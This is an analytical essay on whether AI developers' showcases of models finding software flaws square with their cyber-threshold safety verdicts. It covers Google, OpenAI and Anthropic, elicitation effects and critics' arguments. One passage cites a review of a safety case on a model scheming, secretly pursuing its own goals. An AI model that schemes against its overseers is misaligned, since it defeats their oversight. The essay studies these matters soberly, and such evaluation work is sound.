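Unlike the Cyber models, Argon has a published verdict, "cannot rule out". That verdict still applies when the guardrails are removed, because the CCL already assumes they are absent. But removing them changes the argument for release. Google can point to refusals and monitoring to justify a public version, whereas the case for the Fairwind version depends much more on choosing trustworthy organisations and on those organisations controlling their staff. Google's framework allows this, since it treats a small private release as potentially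 much less risky than a public one.

At the launch, Google publicised a critical flaw that Argon had found in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Wiz, Google's cloud security company, was using the model in a free programme that scans important public systems for serious weaknesses. Google said that the flaw exposed sensitive personal information and that earlier frontier models had missed it. Zorz noted that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

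There may be good reasons for that secrecy, but it leaves outsiders with almost nothing to check. Google did not say how many systems Wiz had scanned, what its staff contributed, or how thorough the earlier models' attempts were. In this case, the showcase and the verdict at least agree.

Argon also beat 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised model then about a month old, in a Wiz test where the models had to attack live websites without seeing their source code. A strong result from a specialised system can therefore be an early sign of what the next general model will do, which is what an alert threshold is supposed to detect.

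#### GPT-5.5-Cyber

This problem is smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber because OpenAI had already rated the general GPT-5.5 High, the level at which it requires strong safeguards. The only higher cyber level a specialised version could reach is Critical. But a specialised version of a Google model just below the CCL might cross the only cyber threshold Google has.

OpenAI also took more account of the scaffold in its verdict on GPT-5.5, which rested partly on VulnLMP, a test that involves long searches of real software, much like those a flaw-hunting system runs. A Cyber version that only refused fewer security requests could do little that the test hadn't already measured. If OpenAI had also trained that version to write better exploits, it would need to check again whether the model was still below Critical, since GPT-5.5 had stayed below that level partly because it had difficulty completing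 exploits.

### What counts as evidence?

Google's framework would allow its assessors to use Big Sleep's and CodeMender's results. In version 3.1, Google says it tries to test models with suitable scaffolding and computing power so that it also assesses "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Google had already produced one such system, CodeMender.

Under the framework, alert thresholds may also draw on expert assessments and "other sources of information", and Google may consider outside evaluations and what it learns by monitoring a model after release. This wording allows assessors to consider a real flaw that Google's own staff found, but doesn't require them to.

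Google is more explicit about AI research, where it may use information about its own progress as well as formal tests to decide whether a model can greatly speed up AI development. It says tests must usually be cautious because outsiders may work harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. But in AI research, Google doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does. If its own researchers aren't progressing much faster with a model, that is good evidence that others wouldn't either.

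There is no such note for cyber, and the difference is partly justified. Attackers may well put more effort into hacking than Google does, so Google's failure to build an exploit would not show that a hostile government would fail too. But this only explains why Google should not use its own experience to clear a model. If Google's staff succeed with a model, a skilled attacker with the same model might succeed as well. Successful flaw hunts can therefore be evidence that a model has reached a threshold, even if unsuccessful ones are only weak evidence that it hasn't.

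### Should showcase results count?

Showcase results have an advantage over most benchmarks because models can run out of hard problems in a fixed set of exercises, but not in real software. Argon had exhausted Google's simulated attacks, but no model has found every flaw in Chrome. Unpublished flaws also can't have leaked into the training data. Google wouldn't need to build much, since its security teams already compare new models on Chrome's code.

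A real search also shows what a model can do with a good scaffold and skilled users. Project Naptime showed in 2024 that results can differ greatly between a weak test and a strong one. An assessor who ignores the company's best system risks measuring only how well the testers set up their own.

One argument against counting publicised discoveries in safety verdicts is that companies choose which results to announce. Google's defenders may also have source code, internal tools and knowledge that an attacker lacks. A verdict based on a few striking finds would favour companies with weak security teams over those with strong ones.

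A flaw is also less useful to an attacker once a defender has found and fixed it. Google reported that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome flaws as the best commercial models, which are much larger. Assessors who counted every discovery as evidence of danger and ignored the repairs would overstate the harm. Companies might also respond by publishing fewer flaws or looking for fewer, which would make software less secure.

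These objections are good reasons not to turn a count of flaws directly into a verdict, but they don't justify leaving the evidence out. Google's assessors can see the failed searches, computing costs and human help that a public announcement omits, so they can correct for most of the selection bias. The exploit that 3.5 Flash Cyber wrote against Google's own service most needed this kind of assessment. Google could have explained how much an expert contributed and whether the general 3.5 Flash could do the same, without revealing anything about the flaw.

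## Can a showcase and a "threshold not reached" verdict both be true?

Both can be true. Google and OpenAI each announced flaws that their AI had found while they judged their models to be below a cyber threshold. None of those announcements proved the verdict wrong, but some made it less likely to be right, and neither company explained by how much.

### When a success contradicts a verdict

When a developer showcases a discovery, it claims that a system succeeded at least once, with particular tools, people and targets. Its "not reached" verdict is a claim that a model lacks a defined level of ability. Both claims can be true unless the success shows that the model has that level of ability. The 2024 SQLite find would have shown that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached Google's threshold if the threshold had been "finds one unknown flaw in widely used software", but Google's actual thresholds concerned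 whole attacks and their consequences.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* suggests checking this kind of claim by asking what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The brief is aimed at companies that test a narrow task and then claim a broad ability such as "reasoning". Between a showcase and a threshold verdict, the verdict is usually the broader claim. A developer that says its AI found a flaw in SQLite needs only the flaw as evidence, but one that says a model is below a threshold is generalising from a few dozen exercises to everything an attacker might do with it.

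A showcase that doesn't contradict a verdict can still count against it. How much it counts depends on how weak a model can be and still produce the showcase. Suppose assessors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has reached the threshold, and that any model at that level could produce the showcase. The chance rises to only 18 per cent if half of the models below the threshold could produce it too, but to 69 per cent if just one in 20 of them could.

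Developers have no agreed way to make this adjustment. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed questions its members had not resolved, including how much evidence is needed to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

### An invented model

The two kinds of result can differ widely for a single model. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a real flaw at any place in some code, and its developer has it search 1,000 places. On average it finds ten flaws, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finding none. The developer can truthfully announce ten flaws even though the model found nothing at 99 per cent of the places it searched.

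The same model might instead attempt an attack with five stages. It has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each stage, and any failure ends the attempt, so its chance of success in one attempt is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. The chance of at least one success is about 2.4 per cent in 10 attempts and about 39 per cent in 200.

The number of attempts matters even more when a developer reports a score on a set of challenges. The last column below assumes 13 equally hard challenges, the number Gemini 3 Pro faced.

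| Attempts at each challenge | Chance of completing a given challenge | Chance of scoring 0 out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 75 | 17 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 200 | 39 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

Google has used between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the challenge, so the whole table is within its normal practice. A developer would probably report a score of zero for this model if it allowed ten attempts, but almost certainly a higher score if it allowed 200.

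A skilled human partner changes the result again. If a person can keep the progress made so far and have the model retry only the stage it failed, the model needs about 17 tries at single stages, on average, to finish the attack, compared with almost 590 if every failure sends it back to the beginning. So one model could find ten flaws, fail to complete an attack alone and still save an expert a great deal of work. Whether it is "dangerous" depends on whether the threshold concerns attacks the model carries out alone or help it gives human attackers.

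The example also suggests why verdicts can change quickly. If the model becomes twice as likely to find each flaw and to complete each stage of an attack, it finds 20 flaws instead of 10, but its chance of completing the five-stage attack in one attempt rises 32-fold, to nearly 8 per cent. With 75 attempts at each of the 13 challenges, the original model would solve about two on average, while the improved one would have a 97 per cent chance of solving them all.

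Google's models went from solving none of the company's end-to-end challenges to solving all of them in 11 months, though the two sets of challenges may have differed. Steady progress on each stage of an attack would be enough to produce a sudden change in the score for whole attacks. The Frontier Model Forum has described the cyber capabilities of current models as the continuation of a long trend, not an unexpected jump.

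The stages of a real attack differ in difficulty, and a model that lacks the knowledge for one of them will fail it every time. Extra attempts may therefore help much less than they do in the table. An attacker may also get only one attempt before a defender notices.

### The test applied to the main pairs

Seven pairs of showcases and safety documents can be compared. In table cells with two parts, the first part is about the showcase and the second is about the safety document.

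| Pair | Same model? | Same scaffold? | Human help in the showcase | Attempts | Stage tested | Threshold clause touched | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite flaw, 2024; Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, the showcase used an older one | No | Chose the target, filtered leads, judged severity | Unpublished; 10 to 200 | Finding a flaw; single attack tasks | Tenfold cost reduction | Compatible, weak evidence against the verdict |
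| Big Sleep's 20 flaws; Gemini 3 Pro | Unclear | No | Reviewed each flaw | Unpublished; 10 to 200 | Finding and triggering flaws; whole attacks | Additional severe harm | Compatible, some evidence against the verdict |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber; Gemini 3.5 Flash | No, the showcase used a specialised version | Unclear | Unclear | Up to five calls on CyberGym; unpublished | Finding flaws and writing an exploit; unpublished | Additional severe harm | Compatible, stronger evidence against the verdict |
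| Gemini 4 Argon's hospital flaw; "cannot rule out" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unpublished | Finding a flaw; whole attacks | Additional severe harm | In agreement |
| Aardvark; GPT-5 | Yes | No | Reviewed fixes | Unpublished; 30 on each simulated network | Finding and triggering flaws; single tasks and whole attacks | Automated discovery and exploitation | Compatible, some evidence against the verdict |
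| Claude Opus 4.6's 500 flaws; its system card | Yes | No | Checked every flaw | Unpublished; up to 30 | Finding flaws; exercises and known flaws | None | No threshold to contradict |
| Claude Mythos Preview's flaws; its system card | Yes | Partly, since the card cites the same finds | Checked flaws, helped with some browser exploits | Up to thousands of searches; varied | Finding and exploiting flaws; the same, plus whole attacks | None | In agreement |

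The table omits OpenAI's March 2026 launch of Codex Security because OpenAI was already treating its newest models as High, so there was no "threshold not reached" verdict for the launch to contradict.

For the four pairs with a "not reached" verdict, no developer published a test of the showcased model in the showcased scaffold. GPT-5 comes closest, since Aardvark ran on it, but OpenAI and its outside testers assessed the model with other tools. A showcase and its paired verdict can therefore both be true, but the verdicts provide little evidence about the showcased systems.

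*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, memory and tools. The argument wasn't about hacking, but a cyber verdict also needs to define the term, because much of an AI system's ability to find vulnerabilities comes from its scaffold.

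The judgements also depend on whose threshold is used. The Frontier Model Forum reproduces two centred on zero-days. Amazon's threshold covers a model that would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, discover new high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's thresholds covers a system that automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them.

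Big Sleep's 2024 discovery would not have met either definition, since Google's experts guided the search and published no exploit. Claude Mythos Preview's exploits would have made a "not reached" verdict very hard to defend under both definitions, though Google's would still have allowed that verdict.

### The case that they conflict

#### Tests that leave out a demonstrated skill

A critic could object to the choice of tests. Google knew that a Gemini model could find an unknown flaw in SQLite, and OpenAI knew that GPT-5, running as Aardvark, was finding real flaws. Neither company gave its assessors a comparable search in 2025, or at least neither published one. A low score on other exercises is weak evidence that a model is safe if the company already has proof of an ability those exercises weren't designed to measure.

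Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued more broadly in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that companies publish results without explaining why those results indicate safety. For example, OpenAI said that its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, although its Deep Research agent had solved 70 per cent of them. OpenAI never said what score would have been high enough to cause concern.

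He was less critical of Google. He thought its reported cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though Google had not said what results would change its conclusion. Gemini 2.5 models solved at most 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and he would presumably have been harsher after Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of weak elicitation, but his best examples come from tests of AI research, not hacking. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while the independent evaluator METR got 0.51 from the same model. When Google DeepMind recalculated the result of its own research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. These cases show that a developer can greatly underestimate a model, but not that Google or OpenAI did so in their cyber tests.

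One commenter on his article claimed that Claude Sonnet 4 could find zero-days and that anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill, but gave no details that a reader could check. The claim is still plausible, since Anthropic showed eight months later that a newer Claude model could find hundreds of serious flaws with ordinary tools.

Determined users can also improve a model's results quickly. Slater, a security executive, told Axios that his company's agents had overtaken every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through extra training and human expertise. A skilled attacker who can adapt a model might make similar progress that a developer's one-off test could miss.

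#### New tests and new definitions

Developers have also replaced their benchmarks as models solved them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to this in *Gemini 3* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a review of Google's safety report. In his paraphrase, Google admitted that Gemini 3 Pro passed the old test but said it failed a new one, "which we aren't showing you at all". He believed the model probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was playing this down.

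Mowshowitz still wrote in the same review that he did not think Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem, and he based his view of its cyber abilities partly on Anthropic's recent reports of real attacks. He also overstated one detail when he wrote that Google had confirmed the model could have won two challenges without the shortcuts it found. Google DeepMind said only that its experts thought this likely after reading the transcripts.

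Stein-Perlman criticised the companies' explanations and elicitation, and Mowshowitz criticised Google's secrecy about the new test. Their points support the argument that the verdicts rested on thin public evidence. Neither critic used a showcase such as Big Sleep or Aardvark to argue that the verdicts were wrong.

The critics' strongest evidence comes from changes to the definitions. Google moved to a test of expected harm in September 2025, which had a visible effect outside cyber. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind then reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed it under the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", even though the new model did better than the old one on at least one of the biology benchmarks.

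So a revised definition can turn off a warning even as models improve. The cyber alert stayed on. One could reasonably suspect that the revision also kept Gemini 3 Pro below the cyber CCL, but this is unproven.

Barrett and colleagues think a claim that a model is safe should specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because developers work hard to give their models many of the abilities that would undermine such a claim. Google trains models for security work and publicises the results, but it never said in its cyber verdicts what discovery or exploit would have overturned them.

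### The case that they agree

The developers' main reply is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so it isn't enough to cause severe harm. This is a good argument against treating each discovery as a breach of a threshold. Attackers could also already search by hand for flaws like the one in SQLite. The Big Sleep team, quoted by ITPro, called manual searches for variants of old flaws "a cost-effective approach" for attackers, so automating them saves less than the novelty of the find suggests.

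The argument is weaker for a model that helps with several stages at once. It also tends to focus on a single catastrophic attack. The Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility that help could instead add up across many novice attackers until defenders can no longer cope. A verdict based on high-impact attacks might not reflect that.

Defenders also work under better conditions than attackers. Google's teams can read private code, run a search for days and ask a colleague how a component works. An attacker breaking into a company often has none of these advantages and may trigger an alarm with the first mistake. A model that succeeds in a showcase could therefore be much less useful in an intrusion.

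This matters a lot when Google's experts use 3.5 Flash Cyber to attack Google's own services, but very little for open-source software such as SQLite, Firefox or Linux, because anyone can download the source code and take their time searching it without alerting anybody. Most of the showcased flaws were in open-source software.

If defenders use the same model earlier and more widely than attackers to find and fix flaws, it could reduce total harm even while making each attack easier. This is a valid reason for Google to include expected harm in its threshold, but the benefit depends on patches, and maintainers have so far patched only a small share of the flaws reported through Anthropic's programme. If a flaw stays unpatched for months, an attacker with a similar model has time to find it independently.

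Google can also point out that its system gave warning when Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold in spring 2025. When it announced version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment, and that it would keep applying safeguards before a model reached a threshold. On this account, "not reached" meant that the model did not yet need the heaviest safeguards, though it could still be harmful.

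This is the developers' most convincing point, because Google took the position before it had a "cannot rule out" verdict to defend. It also answers part of the complaint about new tests, since a company that changed tests only to keep its verdicts low would have chosen tests less likely to reveal dangerous capabilities. Google's harder challenges produced the evidence for the verdict on Argon within a year. OpenAI replaced its saturated tests with harder ones and then reached a more severe verdict on Astra.

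The alert indicated that a model was close to a threshold without explaining how Google had weighed Big Sleep's finds, and OpenAI's 2025 verdicts had no equivalent public warning when Aardvark appeared. The developers' case shows that their statements can be consistent, but it doesn't show that they assessed the showcased systems properly.

### Did showcases predict later verdicts?

If showcases were an early sign of dangerous ability, developers should have issued more serious verdicts later. They did, but the delay varied widely. The table shows the number of calendar months from each showcase to the developer's first verdict of "reached" or "cannot rule out" for the threshold named.

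| Developer | Showcase | Later verdict | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SQLite flaw, November 2024 | Cannot rule out the CCL, October 2026 | 23 |
| Google | CVE-2025-6965, July 2025 | The same | 15 |
| Google | Big Sleep's 20 flaws, August 2025 | The same | 14 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026 | The same | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon launch, September 2026 | The same | 1 |
| OpenAI | Aardvark, October 2025 | Treated as High, February 2026 | 4 |
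| OpenAI | Aardvark, October 2025 | Cannot rule out Critical, August 2026 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Codex Security, March 2026 | The same | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | No threshold | None |

Five of the eight intervals are Google's, and they aren't independent evidence because they all end with the same verdict and so must get shorter as the showcases get later. The eight intervals therefore provide evidence from only two companies, whose first showcases came 23 months and 4 months before their first serious verdicts. Both cases fit the rule that "a serious verdict follows within two years", but by the usual statistical standard, two successes out of two are compatible with a rule that works as little as 22 per cent of the time.

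There is also no useful comparison group for testing whether showcases predict verdicts. That would require developers who crossed a threshold without an earlier showcase, or who published showcases for years without crossing one. Models were improving at almost everything during this period, so nearly any achievement in 2024 would have preceded a cyber verdict in 2026.

The dates of the verdicts are also uncertain. A developer can move them by rewriting the threshold, testing more often or becoming more cautious. OpenAI published its notice on Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical, whereas Google's verdict on Argon appeared in a long report after the model's launch. A "cannot rule out" verdict can also be a false alarm. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear CCL, but Google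 DeepMind later decided that it had not.

Google's alert threshold is a reasonable alternative to the SQLite find as a predictor. The alert came 17 months before the verdict on Argon and six months after the SQLite find. It was a more definite warning, because Google had said in advance what the alert meant, while nobody had said what a flaw in SQLite should imply about future models. Google was too pessimistic about the timing, though. In 2025 it thought a revised model might reach the CCL within a few months, but more than a year passed. Slower progress than Google expected could explain the delay, as could the new definition.

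Anthropic's repeated Firefox experiment is better evidence of a link than any of these intervals because it changed the model while keeping much of the task the same. Opus 4.6 could find flaws in the browser but rarely exploit them. Two months later, Mythos Preview could exploit crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. This suggests that a developer's models can become good at exploiting flaws soon after they become good at finding them, at least for one company's models and one browser.

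### What each side stands to gain

Impressive showcases help developers attract customers, investors and staff. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects Anthropic's claims about an unreleased model to the company's upcoming public share sale. The motive is plausible, but the essay infers it from the timing. It would also explain the publicity better than the existence of the flaws, many of which outside reviewers and maintainers confirmed.

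Selective comparison is easier to document. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how the announcement of PaLM, an older Google language model, could give readers too high an opinion of it. PaLM often did worse when asked to reason in steps, a technique that usually helps other models, and most users came to prefer an earlier OpenAI model. The article notes that such exaggeration need not be deliberate, because a model's performance is hard to measure.

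Google's 2026 test on Chrome's code shows how hard it can be to tell a slanted comparison from a practical one. Google compared 3.5 Flash Cyber with Claude Opus 4.6, which was several months old. Google DeepMind said in a note that newer versions of competitors' models refused to do the task. If so, Google had no better rival to test, but a reader who missed the note could overestimate how far ahead Google's model was.

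With verdicts, developers have traditionally had the opposite incentive, to understate what a model can do, because a serious verdict can delay a release and require expensive security. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write their own safety arguments are exposed to confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Outside testers don't automatically solve this. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of published evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Readers told only that an anonymous outside group agreed with Google can't judge how independent or thorough that group was.

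This evidence shows that Google and OpenAI had reason to lower a cyber verdict in order to release a model, and that outsiders would have had difficulty noticing. None of it shows that either company did so. The counterevidence is two costly decisions in 2026, when OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

Those decisions also complicate the usual account of developers' incentives. In 2025, a "not reached" verdict made a release easier, so it was reasonable to be suspicious of one. By 2026, companies were selling their strongest cyber models to vetted defenders, and a verdict that a model might be dangerous could also help sell it. Such a verdict is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it used to be.
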